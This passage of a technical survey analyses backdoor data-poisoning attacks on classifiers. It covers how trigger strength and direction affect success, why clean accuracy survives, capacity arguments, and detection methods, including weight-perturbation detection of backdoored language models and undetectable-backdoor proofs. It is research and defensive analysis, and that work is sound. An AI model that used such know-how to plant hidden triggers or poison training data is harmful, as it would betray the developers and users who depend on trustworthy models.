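Seddik and Seddik tested their laws on synthetic data and on pairs of image classes, such as handwritten 3s and 8s, from three collections. The image results are a weaker test than they appear, because no model classified a real image. For each pair, they estimated the class means and the covariance, drew 10,000 training points from Gaussians with those values, and solved the least-squares problem on these points. They again set u by formula. The experiment does show that the formulas hold under finite sampling. The trigger was the direction of greatest variance within a class, which they call "cheap", although it is the most expensive choice under their own definition of T.

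The reported fitted exponents are about ¼ and ½ for poison fractions between 0.5% and 18%. An exponent of ¼ is surprisingly high for a 90% target, since the exact solution in the example above gives an average of only 0.11 between p = 5% and p = 0.5%. For a 60% target, it gives 0.23, which is much closer to the law.

The synthetic data allow the fairest comparison of success rates, because clean accuracy was 93% in both regimes. With 1% of the source class poisoned, the success rate at α = 3 was 30% with the squared unit and 14% without it. At α = 5, the rates were 70% and 33%. At α = 1, both were 8%, about the ordinary error rate. The gap was much larger on the handwritten digits, where the rates at α = 1 were 97% and 15%. But clean accuracy there was also higher with the squared unit, at 97% against 85%. In theory the two accuracies should match, because no squared unit can beat the best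 linear classifier on two Gaussian clouds with the same covariance. Something else must differ between the two models, so feature learning may not account for the whole gap.

Seddik and Seddik also trained one network in both regimes, and it needed a smaller trigger in the feature-learning regime than in the lazy one. This result addresses the question most directly, but they do not give the network's architecture. It supports the direction of the effect but helps little in judging the exponents.

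An earlier experiment on real images suggests the opposite. In *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, Hayase and Oh (2022) compared a deep image network with its linear approximation, using CIFAR-10 images of trucks and deer, with a faint striped pattern as the trigger. They optimised the poisoned images against the linear approximation, then trained the network itself on the same images.

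| Poison count n_p | Success rate, linear approximation | Success rate, real network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.2% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 35.2% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 72.1% |
| 30 | 96.4% | 90.7% |

The real network's rate without poison was 5.5%, so a single image was nearly enough for the linear approximation but barely affected the real network. The comparison favours the approximation, because the images were made for it. Hayase and Oh also built the approximation around weights already trained on clean data, so it had features that a purely lazy network would lack. When they built it around random starting weights instead, the resulting images still worked on the approximation, but ten of them succeeded only 11.3% of the time on the real network.

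The lazy models in the two papers are also very different. Seddik and Seddik's has few parameters and unlimited data, so it averages rare samples away, and the poison fraction determines the outcome. Hayase and Oh's approximation has about ten million parameters, far more than it has training images, and fits every one of them exactly. For a single poisoned image, they show that the change in output on a triggered test image is

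(overlap of the two images' unexplained features) / (squared length of the poisoned image's unexplained features) × (error on the poisoned image before it was added).

"Unexplained" means the part of an image's features that no combination of the clean training images reproduces. The poison fraction does not appear in this formula, so more clean data can matter only by shrinking the unexplained part or changing the initial error.

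Even among models with fixed features, vulnerability varies widely. Hayase and Oh repeated the attack on regression with a Laplace kernel, which makes predictions mainly from nearby training points. Ten optimised images gave a success rate of 11% on the data used to design the attack, while one image gave 100% against the network's linear approximation. They attribute the difference to how far a poisoned point's influence reaches. In a three-dimensional example with a single poisoned point, the trigger flipped every source-class point at any distance under the tangent kernel (the similarity measure that belongs to the linear approximation), but only one under the Laplace kernel. Lazy training alone therefore does not make a model safe, because its fixed features may already let one poisoned sample affect distant points.

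## Which triggers work best, and is stronger always better?

In the models of the previous section, a stronger trigger always raises the attack success rate until it levels off. Flynn and colleagues find that a stronger trigger can also weaken an attack. They vary the trigger only in the training data and keep the test-time trigger fixed, because a sticker on a stop sign can only be so large, whereas the attacker can edit the training images freely.

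### A weight that rises and then falls

Flynn and colleagues train a linear model, f(x) = w·x, on the three clouds of the toy model, with a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² on large weights. If the hidden weights of a two-layer network stay fixed, its output layer is also a linear model, with the hidden units' responses as inputs. The output layer matches Flynn and colleagues' setup only loosely, because ReLU responses are not Gaussian and the trigger shifts them by different amounts on different samples.

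Their analysis lets the number of dimensions d grow in proportion to the number of samples n, so the noise in individual samples never averages out completely. In this limit, the trained weights behave like a Gaussian random vector whose mean and spread follow from a handful of equations. For squared loss, the equations have an explicit solution, and the average weight along the trigger direction is

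w·v = Aα / (B + Cα²).

The constants depend on the poison fraction, the noise, the penalty and d/n. If the noise has variance one in every direction, data are ample and the penalty is close to zero, they are

- A = p(1 + 2(1 − p)‖μ‖²)
- B = 1 + ‖μ‖²
- C = p(1 + (1 − p)‖μ‖²)

The weight first grows in proportion to α, reaches a single peak at α² = B/C, and eventually falls as 1/α. When p is small, B/C is close to 1/p, so the peak lies near α = 1/√p. With ‖μ‖ = 1, the peak weight is 0.16 at α of about 4.5 when p = 5%, and only 0.075 at α of about 10 when p = 1%.

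In this example, the model has to make up a shortfall of about 1.5 on the poisoned samples. With a weak trigger, this would require a large weight on v, which would also amplify the noise along v in the clean samples. Because clean samples are 95% of the data, the model learns a small weight and most of the shortfall remains. As α grows, each unit of weight closes more of the shortfall, and the model learns a larger weight. With a very strong trigger, a weight of about 1.5/α closes the whole shortfall, so the error on the poisoned samples vanishes and nothing pushes the weight higher.

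The peak is where these two effects balance. The trigger adds about pα² to the average squared input along v and the noise adds 1, so the two contributions are equal at α = 1/√p.

### Fixed and matched test triggers

At test time, a trigger of strength α_test shifts the output by α_test(w·v). If α_test is fixed, the shift rises and falls with the weight. If α_test equals the training strength α, the shift is

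Aα² / (B + Cα²),

which only rises, towards A/C. The weight still falls as 1/α, but the stronger test trigger makes up for it.

The table shows both versions for the example with ‖μ‖ = 1 and p = 0.05. Without poison, the success rate would be 16%.

| Training strength α | Weight along v | Success rate, test trigger fixed at 3 | Success rate, test trigger equal to α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 30% | 20% |
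| 3 | 0.15 | 49% | 49% |
| 4.5 | 0.16 | 52% | 71% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 41% | 94% |
| 20 | 0.07 | 29% | 97% |
| 50 | 0.03 | 21% | 98% |

Training with a trigger strength of α = 20 works slightly worse than training with α = 1 when the test trigger is fixed. The attack's success rate peaks at a slightly smaller α than the weight along the trigger does, because the weight along the clean feature keeps rising with α and counteracts the attack.

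The last column has the same shape as the linear law of Seddik and Seddik, who use the same trigger for training and testing. When p is small, data is ample and there is no penalty, multiplying the formula for w·v by α gives exactly their result, R × pα²/(1 + pα²), where R is the shortfall of 1.5. The two papers therefore agree about linear models, and their conclusions about strong triggers are opposite only because they address different questions.

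*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) also reports that larger triggers work better. It studies a broad class of learning algorithms and again assumes that the test trigger equals the training trigger. In one experiment with a square patch on CIFAR-10 images, doubling the patch's pixel value from 15 to 30, on a scale of 255, raised accuracy on triggered images from 87% to 99%.

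The mismatch should matter more for a model with a squared unit. Under the limiting law of the previous section, the unit's coefficient is proportional to pα²/(2 + pα⁴), so it peaks at α = (2/p)^(1/4) and then falls as 1/α², whereas the linear weight falls as 1/α. At p = 0.5%, the peak would be at about 4.5 instead of 14. Feature learning would then let a weaker trigger succeed but also make the backdoor more specific to the strength used in training. This follows from the formula, and neither paper tests it.

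### Logistic loss

The decline also occurs under logistic loss, so it does not depend on squared loss penalising outputs above +1. Flynn and colleagues prove that, under logistic loss, the weight along v tends to zero at least as fast as (log α)/α.

The penalty on large weights explains why. At the end of training, the pull of the penalty, λ(w·v), must equal the push from the poisoned samples, which is about pαe, where e is their error. Once the network is confident, e shrinks exponentially as the output grows. If the weight stayed constant while α grew, the output would grow in proportion to α and the push would nearly vanish, so the penalty would shrink the weight. The two can balance only if the output on poisoned samples grows like log α, which requires a weight of order (log α)/α.

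The proof also covers other convex losses whose slope approaches zero on confident correct answers, but the decline it guarantees is slower if the slope shrinks slowly. The result is less precise than the one for squared loss. The weight is zero at α = 0, positive at moderate α and close to zero at very large α, so it must peak somewhere, but the proof doesn't establish where or whether there is only one peak.

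### Clean accuracy rises with trigger strength

A stronger training trigger also does less harm to clean accuracy. When α = 0, the poisoned samples are mislabelled source-class points that contradict the clean data. As α grows, the model can fit them using v, so training on them reduces its weight on the clean feature less. In the example, the weight along μ rises from 0.45 at α = 0 to 0.487 for a very strong trigger, compared with 0.5 without poison.

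A larger weight along μ does not by itself improve accuracy, since multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves every predicted class unchanged. It helps only if some other source of variation in the output stays behind. Flynn and colleagues identify this source as the random error in the weights that comes from training on a limited number of samples. The effect is visible in the example:

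| Training strength α | Clean accuracy, ample data | Clean accuracy, d/n = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 74.1% |
| 4.5 | 82.7% | 74.6% |
| 50 | 84.1% | 76.2% |

With ample data, accuracy dips where the model relies most on v, then recovers. The dip occurs because this reliance lets noise along v disturb the clean outputs. With 0.32 dimensions per sample, the gain from a larger weight along μ outweighs the dip.

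Flynn and colleagues experiment on two CIFAR-10 classes, with 3,072 pixel values and about 9,600 training images, a ratio of 0.32. They estimate that random error in the weights accounts for about 20% of the output variance in this setting, the clean feature for 80%, and the trigger for less than half a percent. They give the poison fraction for this calculation as 5% in one place and 10% in another, but the discrepancy hardly matters because the trigger's share is so small. Clean accuracy in their logistic regression rose steadily with α, as predicted.

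### Does a deep network behave the same way?

Flynn and colleagues repeated the test with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. They trained it to tell aeroplanes from cars and poisoned 5% of the training images, all of them aeroplanes. The trigger was a two-by-two-pixel patch in one corner. They varied its training strength in 20 steps from 0 to 1.5, kept the test strength at 0.5, and averaged 25 runs at each step. A strength of 0.5 changes each colour value in the patch by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

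As in the linear model, the network's clean accuracy rose with α, while the attack success rate peaked at a finite α and then declined. This is good evidence that the effect is not limited to linear models, at least for one pair of classes and one poison fraction.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the mechanism, because a network with hidden units can fail to respond to a weak trigger for another reason. If every poisoned training image contains a strong trigger, a hidden unit can separate them from clean images with a threshold anywhere between zero and that strength. A test trigger below the threshold does not activate the unit, however large the unit's output weight is. The linear theory has no thresholds, and the experiment does not distinguish a small weight from a high threshold.

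### Why low-variance directions are cheaper

So far, we have assumed that the noise is equally strong in every direction. Real images vary a lot in some directions, such as overall brightness, and very little in others. Flynn and colleagues prove that, for a trigger of fixed strength, the weight along v is largest when v is the direction in which the data vary least within a class.

The same trade-off explains this. A weight on v helps the model fit the poisoned samples but also amplifies the clean samples' variation along v. If clean samples hardly vary in that direction, the weight adds almost no error on them. With ample data and no penalty, the variance s_v² along v replaces the 1 in the earlier balance, and the peak moves to about α = s_v/√p. If the variance is a quarter as large, the peak therefore occurs at half the trigger strength.

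Flynn and colleagues checked the formula on synthetic data with 300 dimensions, 5,000 samples and p = 20%. The formula puts the peak at α of about 2.0 when the variance along v is 0.2, and at about 3.5 when the variance is 1.8, with the peak weight falling from 0.32 to 0.18. Models fitted at α = 4 agreed with the prediction. They then trained ResNet-18 with triggers along 20 directions of varying variance, using a strength of 0.5 in both training and testing. The attack again worked best in low-variance directions.

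### An error about high-variance triggers

Seddik and Seddik state the opposite. They write that a trigger is cheaper along a direction of large within-class variance, because it is already large in rescaled units. Their own formula contradicts this. They define the length of the trigger direction, in standard deviations of the noise, as

T = √(v·Σ⁻¹v),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. If v is an eigenvector of Σ with variance s_v², then Σ⁻¹v = v/s_v², so T = 1/s_v. The required strength is proportional to 1/T, with or without feature learning, and so it grows in proportion to s_v. A direction with variance 4 has T = ½, and one with variance ¼ has T = 2, so the first needs a trigger four times as strong. Rescaling divides by the standard deviation, which makes a trigger in a high-variance direction smaller, not larger.

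The mistake is only in how the text interprets T, so the theorems are unaffected. However, it affects the experiments by Seddik and Seddik, which used the least efficient direction for the trigger. The comparison between the two regimes is still valid because the exponents ½ and ¼ do not depend on T.

Placing a trigger in a noisy direction makes it no harder to find for a defender who measures distances in standard deviations. A given shift is harder to notice in a noisy direction, but the required shift is also larger in pixel terms. Under their laws, a given poison fraction and target success rate require the same αT in every direction, so the poisoned cloud always ends up the same number of standard deviations from the clean source class.

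### Variation that other pixels can predict

T also shows that the relevant measure is how much of the variation along v remains after the model has predicted as much as it can from the other directions. The variance along v is the right measure only if v is an eigenvector.

Take two neighbouring pixels, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95:

| Trigger changes | Variance along v | Relative strength needed, 1/T |
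|---|---|---|
| both pixels in the same direction | 1.95 | 1.40 |
| one pixel only | 1 | 0.31 |
| the two pixels in opposite directions | 0.05 | 0.22 |

A single pixel varies twenty times as much as the difference between two neighbouring pixels, yet a trigger on the single pixel needs to be only 1.4 times as strong as a trigger on the difference. The neighbouring pixel predicts 90% of the single pixel's variation, so a linear model can subtract that part and respond to the rest. This may help explain why small patches make effective triggers even in parts of an image where brightness varies widely, since a sudden change between neighbouring pixels is rarer than a bright or dark corner.

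### How small can a trigger be?

If clean data do not vary at all in some direction, the argument above sets no minimum trigger strength. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result. They call an attack successful if, as the amount of data grows, the poisoned model's error on both clean and triggered inputs shrinks as fast as an unpoisoned model's error on clean inputs. When the clean data have no variance along v, a trigger of any positive strength succeeds. They suggest that this explains why triggers invisible to people can work, since images tend to occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. When every direction has some variance and the noise is Gaussian, the best direction is again the one with the least variance, and the strength has to grow like √(log n) to meet this stricter standard.

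The result with no lower limit depends on a learner that can exploit arbitrarily small differences. A penalty on large weights prevents this. For squared loss and ample data, the penalty λ adds to the variance along v, and the trigger makes up half of the shortfall at a strength of about

α = √((s_v² + λ)/p).

With s_v = 0, λ = 0.0001 and p = 0.05, this is still 0.045. Stopping training early has a similar effect. Early in training, the weight along v grows at a rate proportional to pα, regardless of the variance in that direction. An empty direction therefore offers little advantage until training has run long enough for the noise in other directions to limit the growth of their weights.

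### The adaptability hypothesis

The earlier adaptability hypothesis of Xian and co-workers (2023) also favours triggers that move inputs away from clean data. Wang and colleagues, who call it the "adaptivity hypothesis", summarise it as the idea that a good attack should change the model's predictions as little as possible. Xian and co-workers conclude from this that poisoned data should lie far from clean data in probability. Wang and colleagues, whose joint first authors include Xian, turn the idea into bounds on the error.

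How well a trigger works depends on how probable the shifted image is under the clean data distribution. A long shift along a direction in which clean images vary widely may land among other clean images, while a short shift along a direction in which they vary little lands where there are almost none. The model can learn the attacker's label in that sparse region without changing its answers where clean inputs occur. The linear model of Flynn and colleagues is less flexible because a weight on v affects every input, but the harm to its predictions on clean inputs also depends on how much clean data varies along v.

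Wang and colleagues' experiments only partly support the claim about direction. In a two-dimensional simulation with 100 training points, 20% of them poisoned, error on triggered inputs was lowest when the trigger was perpendicular to the line between the class centres. The data also varied least in that direction, so the low error could be due to the low variance or to the trigger's lack of overlap with the clean feature.

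Wang and colleagues also compared four attacks on CIFAR-10 by how far each one shifts the data in each dimension, measured in standard deviations. Three newer attacks, designed to be harder to detect, shifted low-variance dimensions more than the BadNets patch did. This comparison shows only where the attacks move the data, so it doesn't confirm their conclusion that the newer attacks are more effective, and the patch reached 99% in their brightness experiment. The ResNet-18 experiment by Flynn and colleagues is a better test because it holds the trigger strength fixed and changes only the direction.

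## Why does accuracy on clean data survive?

Every poisoned sample in a dirty-label attack contradicts the clean data, yet poisoned networks usually classify clean inputs about as well as unpoisoned ones. The simplest explanation is that if clean inputs never vary along the trigger direction v, the weight a linear model places on v has no effect on its outputs on those inputs.

### A linear model that splits in two

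In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues prove a formal version of this observation. Their attacker adds one poisoned sample, which consists only of the trigger αv and has the label +1. Training the model f(x) = w·x minimises the summed loss over all samples plus a penalty (Λ/2)‖w‖², where Λ equals λn in the notation of the previous section. Clean inputs have no component along v.

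Write w = w_0 + cv, where w_0 is perpendicular to v. A clean input then has the output w_0·x, the poisoned sample has the output cα, and ‖w‖² = ‖w_0‖² + c². Training therefore minimises

[ (Λ/2)‖w_0‖² + clean loss of w_0 ] + [ (Λ/2)c² + loss of the output cα on the label +1 ].

The first bracket contains only w_0 and the second only c, so training splits into two separate problems. A model trained on clean data alone minimises the same first bracket, because any weight on v would raise its penalty without changing an output. The poisoned and clean models therefore have the same w_0 and give identical outputs on every clean input. Peinemann and colleagues call this functional equivalence and prove it for squared loss and for the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)). It holds at any trigger strength.

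They also checked this numerically by adding an input coordinate that was zero in every clean sample and placing the poison along it. The two models' predictions on 100 test samples matched to two decimal places. Real data can contain such directions, for example pixels that no image uses or table columns that never change.

Using the bare trigger limits the attack's strength. Under hinge loss, the poisoned sample reaches an output of 1 once α is at least √Λ, and training then stops increasing c. At test time, a trigger of the same strength adds only 1 to the score of a source-class input, which is too little to flip an input with a score of −2. To prove that the attack succeeds, Peinemann and colleagues therefore assume a stronger test trigger, scaled up by a bound on the clean scores.

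### When the poisoned samples contain clean features

In the toy model, a poisoned sample sits at −μ + αv, so its output depends on both w_0 and c and the two problems no longer separate. For squared loss, it is still possible to solve for the best c first and see how much conflict remains. The shared content of the poisoned samples then acts on w_0 like mislabelled source-class content without a trigger, but with its weight multiplied by

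λ / (λ + pα²).

With λ = 0.001, p = 0.05 and α = 1, this factor is 2%. The attacker has poisoned 5% of the training set, but this conflicts with the clean feature only as much as mislabelling 0.1% would. A stronger trigger makes the factor smaller, which fits the earlier finding that clean accuracy rises with trigger strength. Differences in source-class content between the poisoned samples keep their full weight, but they only push the model to give similar outputs to similar source-class inputs, as the clean source samples already do.

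The separation also holds for a two-layer ReLU network under narrow conditions: the output weights are fixed, clean inputs have no component along v, and the poisoned sample is again the bare trigger. Clean samples then move each w_j only perpendicular to v, while the poisoned sample moves it only along v. Updates from either kind of sample leave the activation patterns and errors on the other unchanged, so the network's clean outputs match those of an unpoisoned network throughout gradient flow.

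Training the output weights breaks this separation because the poisoned sample raises a_j for every unit active on it, and the same a_j multiplies the unit's response to clean inputs. Training on the clean samples then has to correct the resulting change. Source-class content in the poisoned samples also breaks the separation, because a ReLU unit's response to −μ + αv is not the sum of its responses to −μ and αv. Exact equivalence is therefore a limiting case for an ordinary two-layer network.

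### Bounds for directions that clean data use

Peinemann and colleagues also bound the damage when clean data do vary along v. Their measure is the statistical risk, the average discrepancy between a trained predictor and the best possible one. Let r_clean be the poisoned model's risk on clean data, and r_poi its risk on the poisoned distribution, a mixture with 1/n of its probability on the poisoned sample. Then

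r_clean ≤ r_poi / (1 − 1/n).

The proof has two steps. First, clean data make up a share 1 − 1/n of the mixture, so an average over clean data alone can exceed the average over the mixture by at most a factor of 1/(1 − 1/n), which is about 1.001 for n = 1,000. With k poisoned samples, the factor becomes 1/(1 − k/n). Second, the best predictor for the mixture differs from the best clean predictor only at the poisoned sample, which a continuous clean distribution produces with probability zero.

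This bound is weaker than it looks because its right-hand side contains the risk of the poisoned model, not a clean one. If poisoning made training go badly, r_poi would grow and the inequality would still hold. The bound only rules out a model that does well on the mixture but badly on clean data. It also does not depend on whether the backdoor works, since ignoring a single sample barely changes r_poi.

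The bound assumes that each training sample is poisoned independently with probability 1/n, so about 37% of training sets contain no poison. In the actual attack, the poisoned sample is always present. Peinemann and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and point out that increasing k makes a training set without poison unlikely. In their experiments, clean error did not rise significantly, although some models lost a little accuracy.

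The argument adapts an earlier one by Wang and colleagues, who allow any poison fraction p and let the attacker shift and relabel samples from either class. For general p, the factor is 1/(1 − p), and the bound gains a term for how much poisoning changes the best predictor where clean data occur. That term depends on where the poisoned samples lie. In the toy model with unit noise, p = 0.05 and α = 1, about 6% of the source-class and poisoned samples at the centre of the source class carry the attacker's label. With α = 3, only 0.1% do, so the best predictor hardly changes.

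Wang and colleagues also bound the risk on triggered inputs by r_poi/p plus additive terms. The bound includes 1/p because triggered inputs make up only a share p of the mixture, so a model could make all its errors on them and still have a low average error. The table shows the leading terms of both bounds for a model with r_poi = 0.01, measuring discrepancy as the difference between predicted probabilities.

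| Poison fraction p | Bound on clean data | Bound on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0105 | 0.2 |
| 0.15% | 0.0100 | 6.7 |
| 0.002% (one in 50,000) | 0.0100 | 500 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the last two bounds on triggered inputs hold trivially. With one poisoned sample in 50,000, r_poi would have to be below 0.000002 to guarantee a discrepancy of at most 0.1. Peinemann and colleagues write that a bound for neural networks by Yu and colleagues (2024) has the same weakness, with the training loss in place of r_poi.

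Turner and colleagues' attack worked very well at p = 0.15%, so a vacuous upper bound is not evidence that rare poison fails. The bound averages over the whole mixture, so it doesn't capture how clearly a few samples can stand out along v.

Peinemann and colleagues also criticise Wang and colleagues' definition of a successful attack, which compares only how fast errors shrink as n grows. An attack could satisfy it and still have a very large error at any realistic n.

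### Spare capacity

The explanations so far compare a particular poisoned model with a clean one. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, ask instead whether a class of models has enough capacity to fit a backdoor. They assume that some model in the class labels all clean data correctly, that the two labels are about equally common, and that the learner picks a model with the lowest training error. They also assume that the trigger doesn't change an input's true label.

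Their central quantity is memorisation capacity. Take k separate sets of inputs that clean data never reach, such as source-class inputs with k different triggers. The class can memorise these sets if, for each of the 2^k ways of giving every set a label of +1 or −1, it contains a model that

- gives every input in each set its assigned label, and
- agrees with the true labels on clean data with probability one.

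The memorisation capacity is the largest k for which such sets exist. A successful attack exists if this capacity is at least one for sets that valid triggers can produce, and no successful attack exists if it is zero. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), which restates both theorems, adds that a capacity of k lets an attacker plant k backdoors at once.

Their main example is a linear classifier with more input dimensions than the data use. Suppose clean inputs are zμ, where μ has length one and z lies between 1 and 3 for the target class and between −3 and −1 for the source class. The trigger is a vector v of length one at right angles to μ. A classifier with weights μ + cv gives a clean input the score z, so it labels the clean data correctly for every c. Adding the trigger to a source-class input changes the score to z + c, which is negative for c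 = 0 and positive for c = 4. The set of triggered source-class inputs can therefore take either label, so the capacity is at least one. Each further unused direction allows another trigger.

The attacker does not need to know which directions are unused. Manoj and Blum prove that a random direction works with high probability if the number of dimensions d is at least of order s log s divided by the square of the margin. Here s is the number of dimensions the data use, and the margin is the distance from the data to the decision boundary. For example, a random unit vector in 3,072 dimensions typically has a component of length only about 0.1 inside a 30-dimensional subspace.

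The number of poisoned samples the theorem requires also does not grow with n, so the poison fraction can shrink to zero as n grows. In a linear model, a failure rate of ε on triggered inputs requires on the order of (d + 1)/ε poisoned samples, ignoring a logarithmic term. With d = 3,072 and ε = 0.05, that is about 61,000 before any constant factor, which is more than all the images in CIFAR-10. The theorem greatly overestimates how much poison an attack needs.

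The impossibility half of the result rules out only backdoors that leave clean accuracy unchanged. If clean data have some probability everywhere in the input space, any rotation of a linear boundary mislabels some clean inputs, so the capacity is zero. The Gaussian toy model meets this condition, yet its linear classifier can still be attacked. In the previous section's example, an attack with a 71% success rate lowered clean accuracy by only 1.4 points, a loss many attackers would accept. The loss is even smaller when poison is rare, because the first-order effect on overall clean accuracy is zero, with or without a squared unit.

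### Do clean and poisoned gradients interfere?

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, looked for a similar separation in deep networks. They studied 14 attacks and 12 defences, and proposed two properties:

- Orthogonality: the gradients of poisoned and clean samples are roughly at right angles, so learning one task hardly disturbs the other.
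- Linearity: the network's output depends almost linearly on poisoned inputs, and a hyperplane separates the region where the backdoor acts from the region of normal behaviour.

They treat poisoning as two tasks learned in sequence, the backdoor within the first few epochs and the clean task afterwards. To test this, they trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with the BadNets patch, once normally and once with only clean data after the first ten epochs.

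| Training | Stage | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Angle between gradients | Linearity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| poisoned data throughout | after 10 epochs | 71% | 100% | 72° | 0.99 |
| poisoned data throughout | end | 94% | 100% | 79° | 0.99 |
| clean data only after 10 epochs | after 10 epochs | 73% | 100% | 71° | 0.92 |
| clean data only after 10 epochs | end | 91% | 100% | 73° | 0.94 |

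The backdoor's survival through 100 epochs of clean training is striking, but the angles are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues count about 70° as orthogonal, but two random directions among millions of weights would almost always be within a fraction of a degree of 90°. Even an angle of 79° has a cosine of 0.19, a substantial overlap. In the linear toy model, the average clean and poisoned pushes are μ and −μ + αv. With ‖μ‖ = 1 and α = 3, the angle between them is 108°, so the two tasks conflict in that model. The angle approaches 90° only as the trigger gets stronger.

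Their theorem states that the output on a poisoned sample does not change during the clean stage. It assumes that the weights move at right angles to that output's gradient and that the network is close to linear in its weights. These assumptions already rule out a first-order change in the output, so the theorem adds little to them. It also addresses whether the backdoor survives clean training. Explaining why clean accuracy survives would need the reverse condition, that training on poisoned data leaves the outputs on clean samples unchanged.

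Zhang and colleagues report that most attacks tended towards orthogonality. Some had nearly orthogonal gradients from the first stage, and others only after both tasks had converged. Attackers can also reduce orthogonality on purpose with a variant called label-specific poisoning, which lowered it in patch attacks and made them more resistant to one of the defences. Across the study, defences were weakest against attacks with low orthogonality or low linearity. Orthogonality therefore seems to be common but not necessary for a backdoor to work.

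### Can a model keep the accuracy and lose the backdoor?

If a backdoor needs spare capacity, limiting a model's capacity might block it without harming clean accuracy. Manoj and Blum prove a result of this kind. Suppose a linear model can separate the clean data with margin γ, the trigger is no longer than γ, and the learner limits the weight vector's length to 1/γ. Adding the trigger then changes an output by at most 1. A source-class input that scores −1 or below therefore scores at most 0 with the trigger, but fitting the poisoned sample perfectly requires a score of at least 1. With enough poison, no allowed model fits both the clean and poisoned samples perfectly, so the learner can detect the attack from the training loss.

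In *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2022), Cinà, Grosse and colleagues tested the idea on linear classifiers and support vector machines with a curved boundary. They trained these models on pairs of classes from three image collections, with 1,500 training samples per pair and usually 10% poison. They varied the penalty on large weights and, for the curved boundaries, how sharply they could bend, trying up to 50 combinations per pair. In part of this range, clean accuracy was high and the backdoor failed. Larger or more visible triggers shrank that part of the range.

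The paper attributes the region to strong regularisation, which keeps the model too simple to learn both the trigger and the classes. One sentence places it at weak regularisation for linear classifiers. This is probably a slip, because it contradicts the paper's other results and conclusion.

The toy model shows how such a region can arise. Let μ have length one, the noise have variance one in every direction except v, where it is zero, and p be 5%. With squared loss and ample data, the attack success rates are as follows:

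| Trigger strength α, in training and at test time | Penalty λ | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84% | 98% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 84% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 84% | 94% |

The larger penalty shrinks the weight on the clean feature only moderately, and shrinking it does not change any predicted class. It nearly removes the weight on v because few samples support that weight. A stronger trigger restores the backdoor, because the trigger strength needed in an unused direction grows only as the square root of the penalty.

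The evidence from deep networks is much less encouraging. Cinà and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained image networks, one with 18 layers and one with 50, on ten ImageNet classes. They limited complexity by training for fewer epochs or using the smaller network.

| Poison fraction | Layers | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 10 | 95.9% | 41.6% |
| 5% | 18 | 50 | 97.4% | 52.6% |
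| 5% | 50 | 10 | 97.8% | 72.0% |
| 5% | 50 | 50 | 98.8% | 80.7% |
| 15% | 18 | 10 | 95.7% | 88.0% |
| 15% | 50 | 50 | 98.9% | 95.1% |

At a poison fraction of 5%, moving from the most to the least complex setting halved the attack's success rate and lowered clean accuracy by three points. At 15%, the success rate fell by only seven points for a similar loss of clean accuracy, and none of these settings stopped the attack.

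Cinà and colleagues also propose a way to find safe settings without retraining on poisoned data for each one. They measure how quickly the loss on triggered inputs falls as training starts to give the poisoned samples weight, and rescale this slope to lie between −1 and 1. The measure works well for their simpler models. For the deep networks, the estimate closest to their definition was above 0.995 in every setting, although the success rate ranged from 42% to 95%. It is therefore of little use for choosing between settings for those networks.

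### Traces in the weights

A backdoored network can be accurate on clean data and still have different weights from a clean network. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) detects backdoors in text classifiers by changing the weights slightly. The idea is that the units serving a backdoor are dormant on clean inputs, but a small weight change can activate them without the trigger.

They prove a version of this for a two-layer convolutional text network, with text modelled as a sequence of Gaussian vectors. They assume that the clean and the backdoored network have both reached a global minimum of the loss, along with some milder conditions. Let θ be a network's weights and θ' the changed weights, with ‖θ' − θ‖ ≤ ε‖θ‖. For source-class inputs without the trigger, and small positive numbers η and δ, they show the following:

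- Clean network: for every allowed θ', the output is at most −0.5 + 1.5η with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Backdoored network: for some allowed θ', the output is at least 1 − 1.01η with probability at least 1 − δ.

So at least one small change makes the backdoored network misclassify most inputs from the source class, but no small change does this to the clean network.

For intuition, take ‖μ‖ = 1 in the toy model and consider a ReLU unit with hidden weights v + 0.1μ, which is off for clean source-class inputs. Changing its weights by about 10% of their length is enough to bring it to the point of switching on for those inputs. The change needed is 100% for a unit with weights μ, which detects only the target class, and 91% for the recruited unit in the earlier example, which pointed along (9, 4). Weight changes should therefore expose dedicated trigger units more easily than trigger units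 that also serve the clean task, and a network trained by gradient descent can contain many of these shared units.

The defender has to search for the change. In *CLIBE* (2024), Zeng and colleagues look for a change to the model that moves a few source-class texts into a suspected target class, then check whether it also moves other source-class texts. The search needs a limit on the size of the change, because without one the altered model may put every input in the same class. They tested the method on 960 clean language models and 1,544 backdoored ones, whose triggers were features such as writing style or sentence structure. For backdoors that worked on every source class, the average F1 score, which penalizes both missed backdoors and false alarms, was above 0.95. When they reduced the poison until the attack succeeded about 80% of the time, the method still found at least 80% of the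 backdoored models.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no such test can work against every attacker. They consider networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. A malicious trainer uses the prescribed data and training algorithm but draws the random numbers from a tampered distribution. No efficient algorithm can then tell the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even with access to all the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that sparse PCA is computationally hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of detecting whether a collection of random vectors varies unusually along some hidden direction with few nonzero entries.

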